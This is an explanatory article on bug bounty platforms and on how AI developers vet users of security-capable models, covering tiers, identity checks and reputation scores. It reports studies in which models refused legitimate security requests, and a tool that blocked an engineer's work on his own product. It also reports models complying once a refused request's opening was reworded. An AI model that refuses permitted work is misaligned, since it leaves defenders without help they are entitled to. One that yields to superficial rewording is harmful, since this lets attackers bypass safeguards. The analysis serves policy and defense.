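# Bug bounty platforms as gatekeepers for AI security tools: identity checks, private programs and reputation scores

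## Bug bounty platforms and the question of AI access

A bug bounty is a reward that an organization pays to an outsider who finds a security flaw in its software and reports it privately. Many organizations hire a bug bounty platform, a company that publishes the rules, receives the reports, ranks the people who send them and passes on the money. These people are called hunters, though the platforms prefer "researcher" or "hacker".

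HackerOne, an American company, is the best-known platform. Bugcrowd began in Australia and is now headquartered in San Francisco. Intigriti is Belgian, and YesWeHack is French. Synack, also American, keeps a closed team of hunters and selects each member before they see any client's systems.

As of 2026, developers of the most capable AI models offer their models' strongest hacking abilities only to users they have approved. Bug bounty platforms have spent more than a decade deciding which strangers may test their clients' systems, so reusing their checks is an obvious idea.

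### One report, from submission to payment

Suppose a hunter notices that changing a number in a shop's web address brings up another customer's order. Before testing further, the hunter reads the shop's program, its standing offer to accept reports. The program sets rules of conduct and a scope, which lists the systems and kinds of flaw that hunters may test. The hunter then writes a report that gives steps to reproduce the flaw, demonstrates that it works and describes the damage an attacker could do.

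The next step in HackerOne's *Post-Submission Guide* is triage, roughly two to four business days after submission. An analyst, who may work for the client or the platform, checks whether the report is valid, in scope, serious and not a duplicate. If HackerOne's staff do the triage, the report moves to a state that HackerOne's *Report States* lists as "pending program review", and the client's team can still change the verdict and the severity. GitLab's *HackerOne Process* describes the same handover from a client's side. GitLab's security engineers pick up the reports that HackerOne's analysts have validated, and a report may become public 90 days after the fix.

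The client sets and funds the bounty, and the platform transfers the money to the hunter. The client also pays the platform for its services, which are free for the hunter. Bugcrowd pays by PayPal or bank transfer on the Wednesday after the program owner accepts the bug, according to its *Hacker Frequently Asked Questions*. HackerOne's guide gives two different payment times, about two weeks after submission and after the flaw is "confirmed and resolved", and marks its timelines as provisional. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

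Even an unpaid report can change a hunter's record. On HackerOne, a resolved report adds seven points to the hunter's reputation score, and a duplicate of a flaw that the client later fixes adds two. An accurate report that calls for no action leaves the score unchanged. An invalid report subtracts five points, and spam, which includes abusive messages, subtracts ten. Apart from the penalty for abuse, the points depend on whether the finding was valid, which is what a client with many reports to review most wants to know, and depend very little on how the hunter behaved while finding the flaw.

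### Public programs, private programs and disclosure programs

Any registered hunter can join a public program, but only invited hunters can see a private one, and its reports stay confidential. According to HackerOne's *Private vs. Public Programs*, every program on the platform starts out private and may stay that way. This is mostly to limit workload, since opening a program to everyone can multiply the number of reports five to ten times. HackerOne therefore advises clients to wait until they have invited more than 100 hunters and received ten reports. AI-written reports, which take little effort to produce, have added to the workload. In July 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private program after receiving a flood of them, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

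Invitations to private programs depend on performance, so they also reflect a judgment about the hunter, which outsiders have trouble inspecting. *If your bug bounty program is private, why do you have it?* (2018), by a hunter who had reported through both Bugcrowd and HackerOne, compared the platforms to icebergs because the public programs were only the small visible part. Hunters could not even mention that a given private program existed. The essay is old and hostile to private programs, but HackerOne's current confidentiality rules fit its description. An AI developer looking at a hunter's public profile may therefore see a score and very little of the work behind it.

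A vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) takes reports of security flaws, usually without paying for them. HackerOne's *VDP vs BBP* compares it to the "see something, say something" notices in public places. Most VDPs accept reports from anyone, although HackerOne's *Understanding Public and Private Bug Bounties and Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* also describes private ones for organizations that want reports only from partners or customers. Filing a report with an open VDP is therefore weak evidence about a person.

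A VDP normally contains a safe harbor, which is the organization's promise not to take legal action against hunters over the flaws they find. A hunter and an intruder can take identical technical steps, so this promise and the scope are much of what separates them.

### Why developers put some models behind a gate

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release a model called Mythos Preview to the public and instead gave it to a little over 40 organizations. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that the model had found bugs in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. It could also write exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. In 83.1% of test cases it reproduced a vulnerability and produced a working demonstration on the first attempt. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to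 Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reported that access has since widened and that by October the company had folded the limited release into a three-tier program.

AI security tools are dual-use because they can help people defend systems or attack them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to fix the code or break into a system that runs it.

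Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, rank such requests by how much they contribute to an attack. Asking a model to check a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing. Asking it to look for the flaws on the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of common web weaknesses, contributes a little. If the user also asks for an exploit for those flaws, the model is doing the main technical work of an attack. At the far end of the scale, the user tells the model to find vulnerable machines with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and to run the exploit against them. Honest bounty hunters regularly need to ask for an exploit too, because HackerOne's guide asks them for a strong proof of concept.

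Developers try to manage this with safeguards. OpenAI describes two: training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automatic classifiers that look for signs of suspicious activity. Neither can check whether a system's owner has agreed to the test, and both bounty hunters and attackers can claim that the owner has. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused a request, then carried it out when only the opening sentences changed. This is one reason the researchers favor judging a request by its technical content and disregarding its stated purpose.

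Stating a good purpose can even make a model more likely to refuse. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the three models they tested refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 21.8% when the student mentioned being authorized and 11.6% otherwise. Students may have mentioned authorization mainly when asking for something delicate, which would explain part of the gap. The researchers therefore removed the claim from the refused requests and tried them again, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall is probably chance, since only refused requests were retried and the count could not rise. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. But a model still cannot verify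 what users type about themselves, so trustworthy information about them has to come from outside the conversation.

Current safeguards block nearly all of the most sensitive work for users without approval. In August 2026 OpenAI tested its models on a set of requests involving exploit chains, authentication bypass and similar techniques. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, the general version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for approved users, completed 95%.

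More ordinary security work can be blocked too. *Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026) describes how its author, an engineer, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards cut the session short. To get an exemption, the engineer would have had to show a passport or identity card and wait, with no guarantee of approval. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, pointed out that Anthropic's usage policy expressly permits security research on one's own systems, and that the engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Approval is sometimes quick. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and had Anthropic's approval that afternoon. But even an afternoon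 is a long wait for people dealing with a live intrusion, and Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argued that restrictive models slow these responders down while attackers work without constraint.

The engineer's sharpest complaint was that criminals use models without safeguards instead of applying for permission. That is true. Gated access, which restricts a model with reduced safeguards to approved people, holds back only attackers who cannot get equal ability elsewhere, and in April an Anthropic researcher told Axios that other companies would match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months. The case for gated access is that defenders can find and repair flaws in the meantime, so it weakens with each honest defender who lacks access.

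### The four jobs of a gatekeeper

Whoever controls access to such a model has four jobs: to establish who the applicant is, judge whether they can be trusted, limit and monitor what they do, and act when they break the rules. A passport can show that an account belongs to a named person, but not that the person is trustworthy. Even a sound judgment at the time of application can become outdated, because people change and accounts get stolen. Monitoring must also extend over time because, as Linder and colleagues discuss, an attacker can split an operation into many small requests that each look harmless.

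Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which approves security users, covers all four jobs in some form. The right-hand column lists the nearest equivalents on bug bounty platforms, though not every platform has all of them.

| Job | Anthropic's program | Bug bounty platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Establish identity | Government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie | Identity verification; tax and sanctions checks before payment |
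| Judge trustworthiness | Description of the applicant's security work; links to evidence, such as a bug bounty profile | Reputation scores, private invitations, background checks |
| Limit and watch | Prohibited uses; retention of user data for monitoring | Program scope; a gateway, or controlled network route, for test traffic |
| Act on violations | Power to narrow or withdraw access | Warnings, removal from programs, bans |

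*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes graded access to AI in general, has much the same list. It would grant access to the most capable systems based on legitimate need, with identity checks, logging and revocation. The sections below assess how well each platform mechanism does the four jobs. A mechanism may do one of them well without helping with the others.

### Three ways to divide the work

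Individual hunters often have no employer to vouch for them, and at present they can apply only for the lower levels of access at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A platform that vetted hunters and vouched for them to an AI developer would act as a broker. How much of the decision the platform would make depends on which of three possible arrangements is used.

Under *direct vetting*, the AI developer collects and assesses the hunter's documents, grants access and monitors how the hunter uses it, without involving the bug bounty platform.

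Under *platform evidence*, the developer still decides who gets access, but relies on a platform's record of the applicant. Anthropic already accepts a limited version of this when an applicant links to a bug bounty profile. In a fuller version, the platform would confirm details that a public profile does not show, such as whether it has checked the hunter's identity, how they have done in private programs and whether they have ever received a warning.

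Under *delegated vetting*, the platform approves applicants using criteria agreed with the developer, and the developer gives those applicants access to the model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on steering AI hacking abilities toward defenders, allows for something like this. One of its schemes would give large numbers of well-meaning hackers monitored access to abilities such as writing exploits. It also suggests that a third party could run the approvals, for instance an independent body that accredits cyber experts. Such a body might know the field better than the developer does, and it could be more impartial when an applicant is the developer's competitor. It is less clear whether a bug bounty platform would count as independent, since it depends on fees from its clients.

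Even delegated vetting would not move all four jobs to the platform. Gated models run on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer is far better placed to see what a hunter asks the models to do. The platform sees the reports and, where it has a gateway, the test traffic. A hunter could file impeccable reports through HackerOne and use the model to attack a stranger's network in the same week, and HackerOne would not know unless the developer told it. Likewise, a developer would not learn that a platform had banned one of its approved users unless the two had agreed to share information about bans.

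## How AI developers vet users of their security models

Anthropic and OpenAI run the two main systems of gated access for security work. Both sort users into tiers and verify their identities. Anthropic also looks at an applicant's past security work. OpenAI's published steps for individuals mostly involve proving identity and protecting the account from theft.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program into its present system, which has three tiers, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Project Glasswing, a limited release that began in April, gave Claude Mythos to organizations that secure the most critical software. The Cyber Verification Program was for other security teams and at first covered only Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities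 of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Members of every tier can now use the newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and the tier determines how far Anthropic relaxes its cybersecurity safeguards. Its safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay in place.

A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system, and a red team is a group that plays the attacker. The table follows Anthropic's current rules for applicants.

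| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit; individual approval covers one person | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, simulated attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Organizations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
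| Specialized Access | Offensive testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations only | Up to 25 | None set |

Some activities, including denial-of-service attacks and extortion, are off limits in every tier. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator takes up a seat, and an organization that exceeds its seat limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit.

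### What Anthropic asks for

In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the blogger van de Meer (2026) reports applying to the program in September, when it still had a single level, after a block like the ones described earlier. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them.

Individuals applying for Defense Access now show a physical identity document, describe their security work and accept the terms. Anthropic reviews applications faster when they include evidence that staff can check independently, such as a link to a publicly visible bug bounty profile. A screenshot or a LinkedIn page usually isn't enough. Individual researchers may qualify if they have a record of reporting vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic's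 rules set no minimum score or number of reports.

Anthropic also wants the name on the evidence to match the person it is verifying. Employees can usually provide such evidence, but many bug bounty hunters publish under a handle. A passport doesn't prove that the applicant is the person who did the work on such a profile.

Red Team Access requires much more. An in-house red team must show Anthropic that its employer has a serious security program. Accepted proof includes a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least 12 months, a recognized security audit, or the cybersecurity section of the latest annual report. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show evidence of skill, such as a professional hacking certificate, published research or a redacted test report. A year of paying bounties suggests that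 a company takes outside reports seriously, but it isn't evidence about the hunters who sent them and doesn't give them access.

A testing firm can qualify with one strong credential in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalog of known software flaws. Smaller firms without one need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers and a document from recent client work. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

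The security controls also get stricter with each tier. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password. Members must also replace their API keys, the secret codes that software uses to log in, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, members must use a second proof that a fake login page cannot capture, and they can no longer use long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds background checks, employer-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic.

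Organizations attest to these controls themselves. For background checks, Anthropic relies on the employer's word that it screened its own staff and does not specify what the screening must cover.

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and explain which tasks they cannot do with Red Team Access. Operating a power grid does not by itself qualify an applicant. Members of Project Glasswing moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used, Pogorelec reported.

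### What approval buys, and what it costs

Anthropic tested its tiers by running Opus 5.5 five times on each of the ten challenges in CyScenarioBench, which require a model to plan and carry out a multistage cyber operation. Pogorelec reported that without approval the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Multistage attacks are mostly Red Team work, so many of those blocks were probably intended. The test provides little evidence about how the safeguards treat tasks such as analyzing malware. But some bounty reports depend on chaining several small flaws into a serious one, and a hunter working on such a chain would probably be stopped often.

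In return, members give up some privacy. Anthropic retains the data of nearly everyone in the program to monitor for misuse, though organizations already exempt from retention can keep that exemption for internal work. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) described the arrangement as closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters. This is awkward for hunters in private bug bounty programs, because the retained conversations may include details of a client's unfixed flaw that they have agreed to keep confidential.

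Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw an accepted applicant's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI started with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, launched on February 5, 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. It described the pilot as a framework based on identity and trust, and offered still more permissive models by invitation. By GPT-5.5, OpenAI described three levels of access: the ordinary model, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and a specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorized attack work.

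In August OpenAI reorganized these levels under the name Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were complaining of high refusal rates from all the leading models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers to address two causes of refusal. Daybreak Blue removed the automatic filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model at the time, but Sol still refused many risky requests because of its training. Daybreak Red offered a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less.

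The full results of OpenAI's August test of advanced requests show how little Blue changed:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

GPT-5.6-Cyber was the only model that complied with a sample request for a complete tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's stored cookies.

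These numbers understate Blue's usefulness, because OpenAI chose requests near the limit of what it permits and most defensive work is further from that limit. In another OpenAI test, the models searched software for flaws, built a working demonstration and wrote a report, which is close to what a bounty hunter does. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, which OpenAI says is because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A hunter with Blue access therefore has a model that is good at finding and describing flaws but is most likely to refuse when asked to write the exploit.

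The gap between the tiers has since grown. OpenAI's next major model, Astra, crossed the company's Critical threshold, the highest on its scale of dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI released a version that handles defensive tasks but kept some of its abilities restricted, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). On November 5 the company followed with GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. The model found 81 severe flaws in Firefox and wrote 948 exploits for Linux, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym*. OpenAI also rates it Critical, and even organizations already in Daybreak Red need separate approval to use it.

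In August OpenAI announced that both tiers were open to approved individuals. Its current rules offer them only Blue, although OpenAI acknowledges that some individuals have Red access as an exception. Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and several earlier models. On Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue members face the same safeguards as everyone else. OpenAI is working on extending Blue to Astra, but for now independent hunters with Blue access must use an older model to get looser safeguards.

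### Identity, hardware keys and refusals without reasons

An individual applying to OpenAI must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. The identity check includes a government document, "know your customer" checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update. The company Persona carries out the check. An organization instead fills in a form, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then makes its own checks and decides on the tier, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

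Individuals also need a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login and cannot be copied over the internet. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. OpenAI first set a deadline of September 1 and now gives existing members until October 1, 2026. The rule makes it harder for a thief to take over a verified account and inherit its privileges, which an identity check alone doesn't prevent. But OpenAI says someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

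A member who switches off the required account security after approval can lose Daybreak access, and must then verify their identity again and go through another review. OpenAI also monitors how members use the models and requires them to accept a policy against cyber abuse, which covers unauthorized work and work that exceeds the system owner's permission. A bounty hunter's access to the model therefore also depends on staying within a program's scope.

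OpenAI states that its support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. The program is closed to applicants in some regions, regardless of their qualifications. A technical fault in the verification process once led OpenAI to remove access from some individual Blue accounts. The company apologized and asked those users to reapply under current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

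### Using the models for other people

Both developers consider separately whether an approved user may use a model for clients or build a product on it. Their answers determine how far a bug bounty platform could pass access on to hunters.

Anthropic calls work on an organization's own systems internal use. It puts independent bug bounty research in the same category, provided that the hunter follows the program's rules and isn't working for a client. Work for customers is external use and needs a further approval for each service or product. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds:

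- In a *managed service*, the approved company's staff use Claude and review the results before the customer sees them. The customer never prompts the model. Anthropic accepts applications for these.
- In a *constrained product*, customers use a defensive tool built on Claude but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Applications are open for Defense Access, and only with data retention switched on.
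- An *unconstrained product* is anything else offered to customers, such as a tool in which they can write their own prompts. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for these.

A bug bounty platform can't get approval to offer hunters a less restricted Claude through its own chat interface. It could apply for its own staff to use Claude to examine a client's systems. Users of some outside products built on Claude can apply to Anthropic for Defense or Red Team Access through an enrollment link, and Anthropic decides whether to grant it.

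Companies that run bug bounty programs cannot share their access with bounty hunters. Red Team Access covers only the team named in the application. If a company relies on outside testers, the testing firm must apply for its own access.

OpenAI similarly bars ordinary Daybreak members from reselling access or passing it to anyone outside their organization. Work for customers goes through a partner program, whose members include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), partners can build the models into products and services but can't pass on access to the models themselves.

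### One hunter, two applications

Take a hunter who has reported flaws through HackerOne for six years, has a high reputation score and has never set up a company.

At Anthropic, the hunter opens a paid account, applies as an individual and shows a passport. They describe their work and link to their public HackerOne profile. If the profile shows only a handle, they need some way to connect it to the name in the passport. The profile also leaves out reports to private programs, which may be the hunter's best work. An answer should come in about two days, and access then turns on automatically. The hunter can use Claude to check whether a suspected flaw is real, but exploit development requires Red Team Access. This boundary is hard for the hunter to see, because exploiting a flaw is often the most convincing way to show that it is real. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block even permitted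 work.

To apply to OpenAI, a hunter first buys a hardware key, unless they already own a suitable one, then secures the account, stores recovery keys and completes the identity check. OpenAI may ask for further "trust information", and it considers how the applicant intends to use the models and whether they can strengthen security more widely. A strong bug bounty record could help with that assessment, but the steps OpenAI lists for individuals don't include submitting a bug bounty profile, so the hunter cannot know whether anyone will look at it. Successful applicants receive Daybreak Blue and looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol.

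This hunter cannot rise above the bottom tier at either company, even with six years of good reports. Founding a firm would not help quickly, because Anthropic's rules for small firms would require it to wait a year and find a second certified tester. A recent CVE credit in the firm's name could replace those conditions, but flaws in a single company's website, which are common bounty findings, seldom get a CVE entry.

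### The developers as gatekeepers

Selective access has made AI companies a new center of power in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Security firms used to compete mainly through talent, data and infrastructure. Now they also depend on Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions about which models they may use. OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it offers its own security tool, Codex Security, within Daybreak, while rivals that build similar tools must ask it for access to its best models. OpenAI states that a contract or purchase alone cannot secure approval, which addresses the suspicion that access is for sale but doesn't remove the conflict.

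Another complaint, which Anthropic's rules give some support, is that the criteria favor people who already have a public record. Anthropic prefers an entry in a public registry, a certificate that staff can look up or a profile that anyone can view. A newcomer has none of these, and an experienced hunter whose reports are confidential may have few. Anthropic has reduced the problem by accepting uploaded documents where no public link exists and, for Defense Access, by treating such evidence as a way to speed up a review. The bias matters more in the higher tiers, where firms can substitute a redacted report or a client reference but individuals cannot apply.

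OpenAI's approach is easier for newcomers in one respect, since its listed steps don't require a public track record. The company seems to manage the resulting risk mainly by giving individuals less access.

### Why the developers do the vetting themselves

Developers' public statements mostly explain why they vet users. Anthropic argued, while expanding Project Glasswing, that no company yet had safeguards strong and precise enough for a Mythos-class model. Until such safeguards exist, a developer can either block nearly everything or decide whom to trust. OpenAI also argues that defenders need a head start before such abilities spread. An outside broker could vet users for either purpose.

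The better argument for direct vetting is that these programs also depend on the developer's oversight after approval. By default, Anthropic wants people to be able to review the warnings that its automatic monitoring produces. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support such reviews, so most customers there cannot join Anthropic's program, however trustworthy they are. OpenAI similarly ties an individual's approval to the current security of their account, which OpenAI can check at any time and a bug bounty platform cannot.

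OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misuse and also from misalignment, where a model does harm its user never asked for. Checking a hunter's past would not reduce the misalignment risk. OpenAI advises members to run security work in isolated environments and encourages them to use a review mode that can block destructive actions.

OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on outside parties for part of their vetting. OpenAI uses Persona to check documents. Anthropic relies on certifying bodies for evidence of skill and on employers for background checks, and it brings in the US government for the highest tier. An individual bug bounty hunter has no employer to run a background check and may hold no certificate. For such a person, a bug bounty profile is the only record of past work that Anthropic mentions by name, and Anthropic accepts only what is publicly visible on it.

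## Identity checks at submission and payout

A bug bounty profile is evidence about an applicant only if someone knows whose profile it is. Platforms check this before paying a hunter, mainly to comply with financial and tax rules, and before letting a hunter submit reports to a paid program. Bugcrowd and HackerOne made the submission check a general rule only in 2026, for their own reasons.

People easily confuse identity checks at submission with those at payout because one session with one vendor can satisfy both. In *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*, Cyber Security News first attributed HackerOne's new rule to payment regulations, then published a correction after the company objected.

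### Getting paid

To receive money through HackerOne, a hunter needs a verified identity, a payment method and an approved tax form, according to HackerOne's *Payment Preferences*.

The tax form depends on the hunter's US tax status. US citizens and residents complete a W-9, which gives the payer their taxpayer number, as *Referral Resource Hub* explains. Other individuals complete a W-8BEN to declare that they are not US persons. Without it, a US company must by default withhold 30% of the payment, according to Challengermode's *Tipalti Tax Forms*, a guide for users of an esports platform.

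A hunter signs the tax form by typing a name and ticking a box. According to HackerOne's *Tax Forms*, staff then check that the form is complete and may ask questions if the details differ from an earlier form. This review cannot confirm that the hunter typed their own name, so HackerOne requires the name to match the identity verification and does not let the hunter transfer the form to someone else later. Hunters must renew the form every three years.

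HackerOne forbids payments to a third party's bank account, and Bugcrowd's *Setting Up Bank Transfer Payment Method* has the same rule. In an older announcement, Bugcrowd said its staff compare the name and address on the tax form with those on the payment method. Since banks normally identify their customers, the platforms get some benefit from the banks' own checks.

According to HackerOne's *Payment FAQs*, no personal information is needed to set up a self-custodial cryptocurrency wallet, which its owner controls without a company in between. As of its *October 2024 Changelog* (2024), HackerOne required hunters who wanted to be paid in cryptocurrency to verify their identity, and it screened wallet addresses for links to money laundering.

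European platforms make similar checks. Intigriti's *ID Verification Process* explains that, as an EU-registered company, Intigriti must identify everyone it pays, for KYC and to comply with tax and bookkeeping law. It uses the vendor Onfido to verify identities. *KYC*, from the bug bounty platform HackenProof, requires EU tax residents to complete verification before they withdraw rewards.

Under this older system, hunters who wanted to stay anonymous could do almost everything except collect their money. The client still got the report, and the hunter still got the reputation points. HackerOne's payment rules made hunters eligible for identity verification only after they had submitted a report or received a reward. The terms that HackerOne (2026) brought into force on May 11 still allow an account under a pseudonym, but if its owner refuses to provide the details needed for payment, HackerOne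 may give the reward to a charity.

### Verification before the first report

In March 2026, Bugcrowd began requiring identity verification from accounts with ten or more invalid reports. In May, it began requiring all hunters, new and established, to verify their identity before reporting to any managed bug bounty program, public or private. HackerOne adopted a similar rule for its bug bounty programs later that year.

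Bugcrowd gave three reasons for its identity checks. It was receiving many poor reports from new or constantly changing accounts. Some people ran several accounts at once to get around penalties. Others appeared to be using its feedback on reports to train AI systems. HackerOne told Cyber Security News that it wanted fewer poor reports, faster handling of good ones and reputations attached to verified people.

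AI-written reports caused much of this pressure, but the check makes it harder to open spare accounts, not to use AI. A hunter who has to show a passport can't easily abandon a bad record and start again, especially since Bugcrowd automatically rejects a document already linked to another account. Neither company gave keeping criminals out as a reason for the check.

According to HackerOne's *ID Verification*, the hunter signs the rules of engagement and agrees to let Veriff, an outside vendor, process their data. They then have about five minutes to photograph a physical passport, identity card, residence permit or driver's license. Veriff refuses scans, photocopies and pictures of a screen. It may also ask the hunter to take a selfie while turning their head as instructed, which makes it harder to use a photograph of somebody else.

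At the end of the session, Veriff confirms only that it has collected the data. HackerOne emails the decision, usually within 72 hours. A pass lasts 12 months and puts a green badge on the hunter's profile. If it lapses, the hunter loses the badge and can no longer report to bug bounty programs. HackerOne can also ask for a new check during the year.

Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* describes a slightly different procedure, run by the vendor Jumio. The hunter takes a webcam photo of their face, then photographs a document or uploads a file of it. Jumio also shows an upload button for the selfie, but uploaded selfies always fail. The result usually takes a few minutes. Bugcrowd intends the check to happen once and does not repeat it for hunters who verified earlier for a payment or a background check.

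Both companies still let anyone use vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs) without showing an identity document. Bugcrowd wants newcomers to gain experience in these programs. It also exempts "on-demand" bug bounties, a separate product from its ordinary managed programs, from the identity check.

HackerOne's terms also exclude children under 13 and let older minors join if they declare their age and a parent or guardian accepts the terms for them. But the ordinary Veriff check is for people aged 18 and over, so minors who want to report to a paid program must ask HackerOne's support staff for another way to verify their identity.

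Intigriti leaves more of the decision to its clients. It says each client can choose to work only with "vetted" hunters, whose documents and faces Onfido has checked. Onfido also looks for fraud, stolen documents and impersonation. Unverified hunters can take part in programs that don't require vetting, but they must pass the check before they can be paid.

YesWeHack's public rules for testing its own site exclude the wallet and KYC features because third parties provide them. This suggests that YesWeHack, too, verifies people mainly for payments.

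In some HackenProof programs, hunters must pass a KYC check before they can see the client's code. The check protects something valuable that the hunter receives before doing any work, as it would for an AI developer deciding whether to unlock a model.

### What a pass proves

Passing an identity check shows that the verification vendor accepted a document and, if the check included a selfie, that a live person resembled the photograph on it. The check links that person to one account. This helps a platform enforce a ban or trace a report to its author, although a good forgery or a paid stand-in can defeat it.

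An identity check doesn't show what a participant intends to do. Mårten Mickos, then HackerOne's chief executive, addressed this problem after a 2018 US Senate hearing on bug bounties, in *Response to Written Questions Submitted by Honorable Jerry Moran to Mårten Mickos*. He argued that a criminal has no reason to join an ordinary program, because joining takes work, gives the operator information about the participant, and earns nothing unless the participant reports a flaw, which the owner can then fix. Criminals do better, in his view, by attacking from outside. He therefore called the question of whether a program can tell a criminal from a researcher "philosophical or even irrelevant".

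This is a reasonable defense of light checks for a website that anyone on the internet can already attack. But Mickos wrote that programs add screening, such as address verification and criminal record checks, when they give participants something extra, like test accounts that let them go deeper into a system. A hacking model with reduced safeguards belongs in that category, because an attacker could profit from it without reporting a flaw.

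Passing an identity check doesn't establish whom a hunter works for. HackerOne allows self-employed people and employees of independent businesses to register, and someone who acts for a company has to document that relationship only if HackerOne asks. A single identity document also doesn't show every nationality a person holds. Bugcrowd recommends that hunters with several nationalities verify each one, so hunters can choose whether to disclose the others.

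The largest gap in these identity checks is that someone else can use an account after its owner has passed. HackerOne's terms forbid hunters to share, sell or lease their accounts, but a verification badge doesn't show who is using the account months later. Annual renewal narrows the gap, because a buyer would eventually have to produce a document in the seller's name. Bugcrowd checks identity only once. It also requires a CAPTCHA, a small test meant to tell people from programs, before every report, but this shows at best that some human is present. The hardware keys that OpenAI requires address account theft more directly, though an owner can still lend a key to someone else.

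### Honest hunters who fail

Some of HackerOne's conditions prohibit tools that security researchers have ordinary professional reasons to use. A hunter must not use a VPN, which hides a user's network address, or a browser extension that blocks scripts. The phone must not be jailbroken, meaning that its owner has removed the manufacturer's restrictions. Approval isn't always final, because a reviewer may later notice during a manual check that the hunter used a VPN during the session and change the result to a rejection.

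Other failures have more mundane causes. According to Bugcrowd, glasses, facial hair or an old document photo can interfere with the face comparison. Glare can hide a name, and cropping can cut off a barcode. Hunters can fix most of these problems by trying again. Bugcrowd allows five attempts before a hunter has to contact support, and HackerOne allows two. Intigriti allows a maximum of three.

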